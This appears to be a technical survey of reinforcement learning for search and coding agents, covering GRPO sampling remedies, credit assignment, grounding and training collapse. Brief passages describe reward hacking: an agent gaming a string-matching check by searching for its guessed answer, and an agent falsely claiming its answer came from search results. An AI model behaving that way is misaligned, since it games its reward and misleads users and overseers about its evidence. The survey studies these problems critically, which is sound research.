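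The simplest remedy is to sample more rollouts per question. For a hard question with success rate p, the group size needed for a probability τ of getting both right and wrong answers is roughly ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p). An 80% chance requires 32 rollouts when the success rate is 5% and about 160 when it is 1%, and each rollout has to run its own searches.

A fixed group size gives easy questions as many rollouts as hard ones. One could instead keep sampling each question until it has produced both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, for a question with success rate p, this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, which is about 10 when p is 10%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) similarly gives harder questions more rollouts.

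**Dynamic sampling** keeps the group size fixed and replaces the questions. It discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, then samples new questions until the batch contains only mixed groups. The method comes from *DAPO* (March 2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning by ByteDance and several universities. Adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's five changes.

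Discarding rollouts means generating more of them. At a 5% success rate and eight rollouts per group, the software would have to generate about three groups for each one it keeps. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating three to nine times as many samples per batch. DAPO argues that the extra rollouts needn't slow training much, because the longest rollouts usually determine how long a batch takes. But a search agent's discarded rollouts may also have used up paid searches.

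Dynamic sampling also changes which questions the agent learns from. With groups of eight, it discards a question about two-thirds of the time if the success rate is 5%, but less than 1% of the time if the success rate is 50%. Reinforce-Ada criticises this bias toward questions of medium difficulty.

Other methods fill the batch with less computation. *WebSailor* (2025) replaces zero-variance groups with copies of mixed groups from the same batch, and reports a speedup of two to three times over dynamic sampling. The copies contain no new information, though, and give the copied questions extra weight. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) removes questions from the pool once they have contributed to an update, but leaves zero-variance questions in, because they may give a signal later, when the agent has improved.

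**Ordering questions by difficulty** avoids some of the waste before the agent searches. Duncun and colleagues' method, RIDGE, keeps an estimate of the agent's success rate on each question. Each estimate starts with half a success and half a failure on record, so it is 0.25 after one failure and 0.056 after eight, whereas the raw success rate is 0 in both cases. RIDGE favours questions whose estimates are close to those of recently mixed groups, and gives less weight to questions that take many tool calls.

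The experiment trained a 7B-parameter agent to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, using groups of eight attempts per question. The table shows averages over four multi-hop test sets and three runs.

| Method | Exact match | Tool calls, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.269 | 1.00 |
| Skip questions that recently gave no signal | 0.273 | 1.33 |
| Dynamic sampling | 0.277 | 1.71 |
| Favour success rates near 0.5 | 0.290 | 1.19 |
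| RIDGE | 0.306 | 1.15 |

Dynamic sampling gained less than one point while making 71% more tool calls. RIDGE gained 3.7 points, mostly on harder questions. It beat GRPO by 5.3 points on HotpotQA questions requiring three or more pages, but the two were within a point of each other on single-page questions. Duncun and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. RIDGE's low overhead is a little surprising, because the agent attempts 256 questions at each step and trains on only 128.

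### Help with questions the agent always gets wrong

If the agent has no chance of answering a question correctly, no number of rollouts will produce a group with both right and wrong answers. It first needs examples of successful behaviour from another source.

In a **supervised warm start**, a stronger model attempts the training questions, and the agent learns to imitate the successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several alternatives on BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed-document version of BrowseComp. All the methods used the same 3,200 training questions, and the trained models' scores are averages over three runs.

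| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2% | 46.2% |
| Imitation | 24.2% | 48.2% |
| GRPO, plus full solutions to all-wrong questions | 23.5% | 47.6% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 26.7% | 49.4% |
| GRPO, plus spliced guidance | 29.3% | 50.7% |

The Qwen3-8B model had already received a short round of supervised training to learn the tool formats. Imitation alone beat GRPO alone for both models, and GRPO worked better after imitation. But imitation requires the stronger model to write a full solution to every training question, including those the agent could have learned by itself.

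Guidance during training can be more selective. When every rollout in a group is wrong, *PVPO* (2025) replaces one with a correct rollout from a larger model, if the larger model can produce one. Hou and colleagues argue that the agent often doesn't need a full solution, because a long attempt may fail because of one bad stretch.

The SPLICE method picks one rollout at random from a group in which every rollout failed. A larger model reads it together with the grader's feedback, chooses a point to resume from, and writes three short continuations. The agent then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each continuation. SPLICE drops any continuation that never leads to success and trains the agent to imitate the rest, with more weight on those that succeed more often. In one coding example, a continuation that worked in one of three tries got a weight of 0.12, and one that worked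 every time got 0.88.

SPLICE scored highest for both models, but for Qwen3.5-9B its lead over imitation followed by GRPO was only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9. The benefit was clearer in a separate experiment on software tasks that the agent had initially failed, where GRPO agents later solved 8.1% of the tasks and SPLICE agents solved 18.9%. For each group of attempts that were all wrong, SPLICE needs up to nine extra attempts to finish the task, plus the larger model's work.

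A written hint can also be enough. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. One task was to find the artist who appeared most often in a user's music recommendations, but the agent never discovered the function that lists those recommendations. When most rollouts for a task fail, a second model writes a short instruction, and the agent tries again with it in the prompt. The agent is then trained with ordinary GRPO on the new group of rollouts.

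Agents trained with hints had higher average scores than those trained with plain GRPO for all three models tested, even though they got no hints at test time. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the average was 27.4 with hints and 25.6 without. The hints made no difference when training started from a model that had already learned to imitate successful solutions.

### CANOPY: larger groups and smaller drift

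Many of these remedies assume that a single final reward is too sparse to train an agent on long tasks. In September 2026, Pu and colleagues argued that the usual training choices are to blame instead. The first problem they identify is **signal starvation**, their term for the shortage of mixed groups on hard tasks. The second is **policy drift**, in which repeated training on a small set of tasks narrows the range of things the agent tries. Drift makes starvation worse because more similar rollouts produce fewer mixed groups.

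Their protocol, CANOPY, introduces no new algorithm. Its main AppWorld run trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks. To get more mixed groups, it

- samples 32 rollouts per task, or 2,880 per step;
- keeps the hardest tasks, which earlier work with small groups had dropped as harmful;
- sets no limit on how much the agent writes in one turn, only on the whole rollout.

To limit drift, training makes one update from each batch and then generates new rollouts. It also adds a small KL penalty toward the original model. Every token has equal weight, so tokens in long rollouts don't count for less. The reward is 1 if the result passes every test and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 50 turns in training and 100 at test time.

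With the larger budget, the trained agent completed 83.2% of AppWorld's normal test tasks, compared with 32.4% for the original model. On a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps, the trained agent completed 66.1% and the original model 19.7%. These are averages over four runs. The single run that Pu and colleagues submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% on the normal set and 67.6% on the harder one, which put it first in February 2026. Two systems built on Anthropic's much larger Sonnet models have higher reported scores on the normal set, although one used a different protocol.

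Pu and colleagues also applied the approach to SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. The share of problems Qwen3.5-9B solved rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger budget at test time. They changed several settings, including a smaller group size of 16 and a penalty of 0.2 for producing no usable fix. The penalty resembles the one that stopped search agents from avoiding answers.

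To find out which choices mattered, they retrained the AppWorld agent six times, changing one part of the training setup each time. The table gives scores on the normal test set with the 50-turn budget, and the policy's entropy at the end of training, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A low value means the model keeps writing much the same thing.

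| Version | Score | Change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% | | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Equal weight per rollout, not per token | 74.1% | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| No hardest tasks | 73.5% | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | −16.4 | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 | 0.036 |

The two largest effects are the hardest to interpret. The version with groups of eight trained on a quarter as many rollouts, so some of its drop in performance may come from having less data. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal compute the most important missing check on their central claim. Making two updates per batch doubled the number of updates and halved the rollouts behind each one, so it didn't isolate the effect of using slightly old data. Each version was also trained only once.

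The training logs give the diagnosis some support. With groups of 32, all-wrong groups disappeared within about ten steps. After that, all-correct groups became the main source of lost signal, and the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups the longest. Larger groups may therefore have helped mostly by catching rare failures on tasks the agent had nearly mastered. The result for the hardest tasks also fits the claim that they are harmful only when groups are small, but Pu and colleagues didn't test removing them when training with groups of eight.

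"Minimal" here refers to the number of components, and the main run still took about 2,690 GPU-hours. It also depended on reliable servers, because a crash that earns a reward of 0 looks the same as a failure by the agent. Before Pu and colleagues fixed such faults, similar runs levelled off at around 47%, compared with 73–74% afterwards. A search agent whose search engine times out would face the same problem.

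AppWorld and SWE-bench are coding environments, so applying these results to search is an inference. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of this kind. Short-answer search has the automatic grader their approach needs, but a guess can match a reference answer more easily than it can pass a full set of software tests. Additional rollouts also help less if the agent reads the same pages in all of them.

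### More rollouts or partial credit?

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach to Pu and colleagues. They keep groups of five and give failed rollouts partial credit for retrieving a passage that contains the answer. When they gave this credit only in groups where every rollout failed, a 3B agent's average exact match on four multi-hop datasets rose from 0.254 to 0.300. Extending the credit to every group gave 0.295, which suggests that it was needed in the all-wrong groups and not in the others. However, much of the 4.6-point gain comes from 15 more correct answers on Bamboogle, a small dataset. Without Bamboogle, the gain is 2.2 points.

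Dou and colleagues also favour partial credit. Their agent averaged 64.7 over five search benchmarks when trained with scores for intermediate progress, against 61.2 with GRPO-style advantages. Their method also stops comparing rollouts within a group, so the gain may not come from partial credit alone.

Pu and colleagues object that partial credit can reward steps that don't help reach the right answer, much as token F1 rewarded "Jackson, Mississippi". But their evidence is weak. The 1.8-point loss with partial credit comes from one run, and they themselves call it suggestive. They also tested this with groups of 32, where groups with only wrong answers soon disappeared, so partial credit had little room to help.

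The two results are therefore compatible. Partial credit may help when groups are small and become unnecessary when they are large. It also adds less computation than more sampling does. It lengthened each training step of Ma and colleagues' 3B agent by about 10%, while going from five rollouts to 32 means generating 6.4 times as many. At a success rate of one in a thousand, even 32 rollouts give a mixed group only about 3% of the time, so partial credit or outside guidance is more practical for such questions.

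## Why does one final reward misjudge individual searches?

GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, so in a correct attempt at the perfume question, a pointless third search gets as much credit as the search that found the singer's birthplace. In a failed attempt, a query that found the right page gets the same blame as the misreading that followed it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame.

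In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky described this problem in chess, asking how a machine that wins a game should divide the credit among its many decisions. He argued that dividing it equally works only when the decisions are largely independent, and that a machine limited to such problems can't solve very hard ones. He also described a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It made the individual instructions in each successful program more likely to appear again. It solved a few extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

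### The cost of sharing one reward

Uniform credit can still work because many of its mistakes average out. A useless search appears about as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones, so its rewards and penalties cancel over many rollouts, while a useful search appears more often in successful ones and is reinforced overall. Until there are enough rollouts, though, the useless searches add noise to the update.

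Suppose an agent runs T searches, choosing between two queries with equal probability each time, and only one of the searches matters. If the agent picks the better query in that search, it answers correctly 75% of the time, and otherwise 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 after a correct answer and −0.5 after a wrong one (ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation). Because the two queries are equally likely, the gradient term ∇ log π is +0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. Each search therefore contributes +0.25 or −0.25 to the update.

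- The search that matters contributes +0.25 in 75% of rollouts and −0.25 in the rest. Its mean is 0.125, which is the signal, and its variance is 3/64.
- Every other search contributes +0.25 or −0.25 equally often. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4/64.

The total variance is 3/64 + 4(T − 1)/64, or (4T − 1)/64, while the squared signal stays at 1/64. Averaging over N rollouts divides the variance by N, so it equals the squared signal when N = 4T − 1. That takes 3 rollouts with one search, 11 with three, 39 with ten and 119 with thirty. If training could credit only the search that mattered, 3 rollouts would be enough for any number of searches.

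*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the variance is the size of the gradient term multiplied by the variance of the reward around its baseline. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is never more than 0.25, so it can't grow exponentially with the length of the task, as the paper argues reward variance can. The noise here grows because more actions share the reward.

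GRPO also compares every step with the same baseline, the group's average reward. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts this with methods that use a value function to compute a separate advantage for each turn. Such methods can give almost no credit to a search that leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged. With Search-R1's settings, however, PPO still includes the final reward in every advantage, so a useless search is encouraged or discouraged by chance.

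### Four kinds of rollout

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that when the only label is the outcome, a step can be judged only by the difference it makes to outcomes. This is harder to do for a search agent's steps because the agent can sometimes answer from memory.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, sort rollouts using two checks. The first is whether any search result contained the reference answer, and the second is whether the agent's final answer matched it. For the perfume question, the four combinations would look like this:

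| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Found evidence** | Retrieves the birthplace and answers "McComb, Mississippi" | Retrieves the birthplace but answers "Jackson, Mississippi", or runs out of turns |
| **Found no evidence** | Answers "McComb, Mississippi" from memory | Never retrieves the birthplace and answers "Houston, Texas" |

The outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It therefore penalises good searches when the agent misuses the results, and rewards fruitless searches when the agent already knows the answer.

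Liu and colleagues derive a formula for how much GRPO favours the rollouts that found evidence. Suppose a fraction p of the n rollouts in a group found it. Let a be the share of those rollouts that were correct, and b the share of the others that were correct. The difference, Δ = a − b, is the grounding gap. If σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages of the evidence-finding rollouts add up to

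n · p · (1 − p) · Δ / σ

The formula follows from the group's mean reward, μ = pa + (1 − p)b. The np evidence-finding rollouts have an average reward of a, so their advantages add up to np(a − μ)/σ. Since a − μ = (1 − p)(a − b) = (1 − p)Δ, this total equals np(1 − p)Δ/σ. All the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the other rollouts get the same total with the opposite sign.

Take a group of eight in which four rollouts found the evidence, and three of those four answered correctly. The result depends on how many of the other four answered correctly from memory:

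| Correct from memory | Grounding gap | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total for the evidence-finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | −0.25 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −1.51 |

When one rollout that found no evidence answers correctly from memory, GRPO gives a higher average advantage to the rollouts that found evidence, although the searches in the rollout that misused its evidence still get an advantage of −1.00. When three answer correctly from memory, the two groups have the same average advantage. When four do, the rollouts that found nothing have the higher average.

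The last result is consistent with the reward, which measures only whether an answer is right. Answers from memory were right every time on that question, while those from agents with evidence were right only 75% of the time. The reward doesn't measure whether an answer has a source, which matters to anyone who wants to check it. An agent that learns to rely on memory for familiar questions may also do so when its memory is wrong.

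Liu and colleagues note that the formula adds up advantages, while the actual update also depends on each token's gradient. The formula therefore shows which rollouts GRPO favours overall, but not exactly how the agent's queries will change.

### What happened during training

Liu and colleagues trained a 3B model with the Search-R1 recipe and sampled its rollouts at four stages. They looked at each rollout's searches up to and including the first one that returned the answer. Before training, 51% of the tokens in these searches were in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer or none. The share was lowest after 900 steps, at 38%, so the problem shrank as the agent improved, but much of this useful search text was still in failed rollouts.

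The opposite error became more common. In rollouts with correct answers, the share of tokens from searches made after the evidence had appeared, or from rollouts that never found it, rose from 33% to 40%.

The clearest loss of grounding was on Bamboogle. Exact match rose from 12.0% to 28.0% after training, but the share of correct answers with retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Under the looser definition of correctness used for that share, the agent had evidence for 21 of its 25 correct answers before training and 15 of 35 afterwards, so all of the gain came from answers without evidence.

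The share also fell on MuSiQue, from 88.3% to 71.8%, but it rose on the other five test sets, and the average over all seven rose from 75.0% to 76.9%. Training for accuracy can therefore reduce grounding, but there is no evidence here that it usually does. The way GRPO assigns credit may have caused the two declines. That explanation fits the formula, but these results don't prove it.

### Adjusting the credit by up to 10%

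Liu and colleagues propose Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA), which keeps the outcome reward and adjusts the advantage of each part of a rollout. The table shows the largest adjustment for each part, as a percentage of the advantage's size. A plus sign means the adjustment makes the tokens more likely.

| Rollout | Searches up to the first evidence | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
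| Found evidence, correct | +5% | −1% | +10% |
| Found evidence, wrong | +5% | −2% | −10% |
| Found evidence, ran out of turns | +5% | −1% | none |
| No evidence, correct | | −2% | −1% |
| No evidence, wrong | | none | none |

If a rollout with an advantage of −1.00 found the evidence but gave a wrong answer, GCA could raise the advantage of its useful searches to −0.95 and lower that of its answer to −1.10. Within each part, GCA raises the advantage most for choices the model was unsure about and lowers it most for choices the model was confident about, such as a wrong year. If a rollout answers correctly without finding evidence, GCA reduces the answer's credit only when the document collection contains the answer. Otherwise, it leaves the rollout out of the update.

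The 10% limit means that GCA never makes positive credit negative or negative credit positive. It could raise the total credit for the useful searches from 0 to about +0.17 in the group where three rollouts answered correctly from memory, but only from −1.51 to −1.32 in the group where all four did. A group whose rewards are all equal still gives no signal, because the adjustment is a percentage of zero.

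Liu and colleagues chose a small limit because larger adjustments made training unstable. In one run with much larger adjustments, the policy's entropy rose from 0.67 to 6.6 within 145 steps, and then training collapsed.

They tested GCA on the usual seven sets, with the following average results:

| Model and method | Exact match | Questions with evidence found | Correct answers with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
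| 3B, Search-R1 | 37.4% | 45.8% | 76.9% |
| 3B, GCA | 43.1% | 64.7% | 93.4% |
| 30B, Search-R1 | 46.3% | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| 30B, GCA | 52.6% | 71.9% | 94.1% |

With GCA, the 3B agent became better at finding evidence but not at using it. When it had found evidence, it answered 66.0% of questions correctly with Search-R1 and 66.2% with GCA. The gains were largest on the multi-hop sets, including 9.2 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

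Liu and colleagues argue that this small adjustment has a large effect because it always favours searches that find evidence, so its effect accumulates, whereas the credit and blame from outcomes partly cancel. In an ablation that gives this some support, the 3B score fell to 40.3% when they stopped distinguishing useful searches from later ones. GCA also used a stronger KL penalty than Search-R1, but Search-R1 scored only 36.6% with the same penalty.

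The size of the gain is less certain than it looks in the table. The GCA scores are averages over three training runs, but the researchers report no spread across runs for Search-R1. Their sensitivity tests also include two settings that are equivalent under the formula, because one halves every coefficient and the other halves the overall scale. These scored 41.2% and 43.7%, so differences of two or three points between single runs may be noise. Still, ten of the eleven alternative settings tested at 3B beat Search-R1.

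### What string matching misses

GCA treats a search as successful if its results contain the exact text of the reference answer. Liu and colleagues tested how often this misses real evidence, using the supporting documents that come with HotpotQA's 90,447 training questions. These documents lacked the answer text for 3.61% of the questions. Almost all of them were yes-or-no questions, since a passage can show that two directors had the same nationality without containing the word "yes". When the team excluded yes-or-no questions, the rate fell to 0.04%.

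The test doesn't measure the opposite error, where a passage contains the answer but doesn't support it. The matcher ignores word boundaries, so a short answer like "Rome" would match a passage about Romeo. About 16% of the training questions have an accepted answer of four characters or fewer. Even a correct match may not be evidence, since a list of towns in Mississippi could contain "McComb, Mississippi" without mentioning Britney Spears.

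The matcher also credits every search before the first match, including useless ones, and treats every later search as redundant, even if the agent was checking a doubtful source. An agent could exploit this by guessing an answer and searching for it by name, which would probably return a page containing the string. Liu and colleagues don't report this behaviour. But they use the same kind of string match to train the agent and measure its grounding, so the rise in grounding from 76.9% to 93.4% is weaker evidence than the gain in exact match.

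### Separating memory from sources

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer with an invented source. Asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803, a Search-R1 agent retrieved three passages, none of which named the place. It then claimed to know from the search results that the answer was Paris. Because the answer was correct, training would reward every step, including the false claim about the source.

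SOAR requires the agent to state whether it is using the model's memory or search results before it answers. Whenever the agent searches, the software also gives the query to the same model in a fresh context and asks it to list relevant facts from memory. The agent then sees this list labelled "internal" and the search results labelled "external". The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.1 if the answer matches the source the agent named. As defined, the 0.1 doesn't require the answer to be correct.

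A language model judged whether each agent's reasoning rested on the information in its context. The table shows how often it found fabricated evidence in the 3B agents' reasoning.

| Version | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| Two lists, no reward for matching the source | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
| Full SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

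Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 197. However, the information block in SOAR's prompt includes facts the model recalled from memory, so an answer based on them can count as grounded. Some of the improvement may therefore come from labelling recalled facts as memory, rather than from finding more evidence. The labels are useful to readers, but the recalled facts may still be wrong.

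Average exact match rose from 0.372 to 0.414 for the 3B model and from 0.415 to 0.448 for the 7B model. On the four multi-hop sets, the two lists alone accounted for 2.5 of the 3B model's 3.9-point gain. Huang and colleagues' repeated runs vary only the sampling at test time, so they don't show how much the results would change if the agents were retrained.

They also replaced correct search results with misleading ones in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions the model could answer from memory. The 7B SOAR agent lost 1.9 points and the Search-R1 agent lost 3.9. But SOAR gives every search in a rollout the same credit.

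### When is one reward enough?

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that, in mathematics, a model trained on labels for every step was better at picking a correct solution from 500 candidates than one trained on outcome labels. Outcome labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. However, both models were ranking finished solutions, which is a different task from training an agent by reinforcement learning.

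In theory, the disadvantage of having only a final reward can be modest. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed set of recorded rollouts, where each rollout's total reward is the sum of hidden step rewards, and look for a scoring function whose step scores add up to the recorded totals. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the total, which is possible if the items appear in enough different combinations.

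The corresponding condition, state–action coverage, is measured by C, the largest factor by which the policy being evaluated takes an action in a given state more often than that state–action pair appears in the recorded data. With n rollouts of H steps, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most proportional to H^(3/2) · √(C/n), apart from a term for the complexity of the scoring functions. Outcome rewards therefore need more data, but the extra amount grows only polynomially with H. The data must cover each step, which can be exponentially easier than covering every complete rollout.

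Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of rollouts needed to get within ε of the best policy grows as H⁴/ε² with one total reward, compared with H³/ε² with step rewards, where H is the number of steps. For a ten-step task, that is roughly ten times as much data, ignoring constants. The gap remains even when every action has a predictable result, because it comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

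Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that, under a related coverage condition, a final reward is almost as good as step rewards for an agent that collects its own data. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on d features. With step rewards, the agent can learn from a number of episodes that grows as d², while with only a final reward it needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

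Ren and Xie consider another bad case, closer to search, in which a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. The data comes from an agent that chooses at random between two actions at each step, so almost every rollout fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Their bound implies that getting close to the best policy for a task with H steps takes at least 2^(H−2) rollouts in the worst case, or about 262,000 for 20 steps.

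A multi-hop question has some of this structure, because one wrong link can ruin the answer. But a search agent can often recover by searching again, and its initial choices are much better than random. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes all of them in about 12% of attempts, while one that guesses between two options at each step does so in about one in a million. A search agent can also collect new rollouts as it improves, whereas this bound applies to a fixed set of data.

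Search agents meet some of the assumptions behind the favourable results. Chen and colleagues designed a simpler algorithm for predictable environments, which suits searches of a fixed index but not of the live web. A single final reward can also be treated as a sum of step rewards in which every step except the last earns zero.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so the state at the last step contains the entire rollout. Covering every state and action therefore requires covering every complete rollout, which Jia and colleagues wanted to avoid. The favourable results help only if the model can treat different histories as equivalent, for example by recognising that two differently worded queries both led it to identify Britney Spears. Neural networks generalise in this way, but nobody has shown that they do it well enough to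 meet the theorems' conditions.

The theorems also concern what some algorithm could learn from the data, and they don't cover GRPO. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes. A better method might therefore assign credit more accurately from the same final reward. It still wouldn't train an agent to use evidence over an equally accurate memory, because the only goal in these theorems is to maximise the reward.

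## Why can training make correct answers less likely?

Right and wrong attempts at a question often begin in nearly the same way, so penalising a good search because its rollout failed can also make successful rollouts less likely. Three groups of researchers have linked this effect to training collapse in search agents, where reward rises for tens or hundreds of training steps and then falls permanently, while the agent's writing turns into nonsense. All three think GRPO's penalties contribute to the collapse, but they attribute it to different parts of the training process.

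### How a penalty spreads to correct rollouts

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two rollouts for a question about who won the 2015 grand final in Australia's National Rugby League (NRL). One searched for "NRL grand final 2015 winner" and the other for "who won nrl grand final 2015", and both retrieved passages about the match. The first answered "North Queensland Cowboys", which is correct. The second answered "North Queensland", which exact match scores as 0, though token F1 would give it 0.8. GRPO then reinforces the first query and penalises the second, although they were equally good.

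When two rollouts open with exactly the same text, the opposing updates largely cancel. *DaGRPO* (2025) gives the net push on a shared token as proportional to

(A₁/L₁ + A₂/L₂) · ∇ log π

where A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of the correct and the wrong rollout, and L₁ and L₂ are their lengths in tokens. With one rollout of each kind and equal lengths, the sum is zero. In larger groups the cancellation is only approximate, and *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes the remainder as noise that makes the shared opening unstable.

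The remainder can also push training in the wrong direction. Suppose five rollouts share the same opening, and two are correct, with advantages of +1.22, while three are wrong, with advantages of −0.82. If the correct rollouts are 300 tokens long and the wrong ones 200, dividing each advantage by its rollout's length and adding the results gives 2 × 1.22/300 − 3 × 0.82/200, or about −0.004, so a good opening becomes less likely. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Deng and colleagues write down, avoid this length effect by giving every token equal weight.

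Text that is similar but not identical might explain a long, steady fall in probability, which cancellation doesn't explain. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its hidden state, a vector that summarises the context so far. Similar contexts have similar hidden states, so an update that lowers a token's probability in one context tends to lower it in the other too.

Deng and colleagues prove a theorem about this. In simplified form, the interference with a correct action (one turn of the model's own text) is

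G = Σ(wrong rollouts) |A| · α · ⟨h, h′⟩ − Σ(correct rollouts) |A| · α · ⟨h, h′⟩

The sums compare each token of the correct action with every token in the group's wrong and correct rollouts. The product ⟨h, h′⟩ is large when the two hidden states are similar. The factor α compares the model's prediction errors at the two tokens. Each error is the gap between the token the model wrote and the probabilities it had assigned. As G grows, the likelihood of the correct action rises less and may eventually fall.

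The theorem therefore implies that penalties do the most harm when the wrong rollouts have hidden states similar to those of the correct ones and the model assigns the wrong rollouts a low likelihood. To see the effect of likelihood, suppose a correct and a wrong rollout contain the same token, and the model had the same next-token probabilities at both positions. If it gave that token a probability of 0.9, α is at most 0.02. If it gave the token a probability of 0.5, α is at least 0.25, so penalizing the token in the wrong rollout disturbs the one in the correct rollout at least 12 times as strongly.

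Low confidence enlarges both the helpful and harmful sums in the formula, so it doesn't determine which is larger. The harmful sum grows relative to the helpful one when wrong rollouts are less likely than correct ones, as Deng and colleagues observed from about step 80, or when wrong rollouts are longer and so contribute more terms. In one of their examples, about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the wrong rollout began with a long stretch of gibberish, while the correct one was short. The theorem describes an instantaneous change under simplified assumptions about the network. It gives conditions that favour a fall in likelihood, but doesn't predict that training will collapse.

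### Lazy likelihood displacement

The name for this effect comes from an earlier paper on mathematics. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, called it lazy likelihood displacement (LLD). The version for search agents compares the log-likelihood of an action before and after training:

Δ = ln π_after(action) − ln π_before(action)

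LLD occurs when Δ ≤ ε, where ε is a small number that may be zero or negative. It is called "lazy" because the definition also covers a correct action whose likelihood barely rises. For a whole rollout, Δ is the sum over its actions, excluding the retrieved passages.

In the mathematics paper, Deng, Ren and colleagues isolated the effect of penalties by making a single GRPO update on one question at a time and measuring how much the likelihood of the correct solutions changed. They then restored the original model and repeated the update without penalties, by setting all negative advantages to zero. For many questions, the likelihood rose several times as much without the penalties. This is good evidence that penalties limit how much the likelihood of correct solutions rises, at least over one update. But a model trained entirely without penalties scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained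 with ordinary GRPO, so the penalties also helped the model learn.

Deng and colleagues saw the likelihood of correct rollouts go through three phases when training search agents. At first it stagnated while reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120 it fell slowly, although reward was still rising and the gradients looked normal. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and training collapsed. Reward had begun to fall before the gradients exploded.

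Reward can rise while likelihood falls because likelihood is measured for one particular text, and many texts can end in the same answer. If an agent spreads its probability over a hundred phrasings that all lead to "McComb, Mississippi", each phrasing becomes less likely, but the agent is no less likely to give that answer. A falling likelihood is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent has lost ability. By step 140, though, the agent's writing had become worse. Even the correct NRL rollout begins, "To direct to the original accessible information efficiently".

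Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test on a 3B search agent, with eight rollouts for each of the first 50 training questions. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update lowered the average likelihood of the correct rollouts on more than half of the questions that had both correct and incorrect rollouts. They describe this as a death spiral, in which lower likelihood makes the next update more damaging. The model's entropy also rose sharply, but response length and the frequency of valid searches barely changed, so longer rollouts don't explain the decline.

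They also measured how often wrong rollouts began with a correct search, defined as one that retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout. The share rose steeply during training and reached about 60% by step 140. Over the same period, the likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second, dropping below it at around step 110, when the share was about 50%. This pattern would fit if penalties on good first searches were causing the fall in likelihood. However, the share of matching searches should also rise in any agent that is learning to search, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

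Retrieved text may make search agents more vulnerable than models that only reason. This text is often unlike anything the model would write, so the model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Deng and colleagues found that, in both a 3B and a 7B model, responses became less likely with each additional round of searching.

### LLDS: a brake on falling likelihood

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the training loss when an action's likelihood falls in a rollout with an advantage of zero or more. To check an action, LLDS adds up the changes in its tokens' log-likelihoods since sampling. If the total is negative, the penalty is the sum of the decreases, ignoring any tokens that became more likely.

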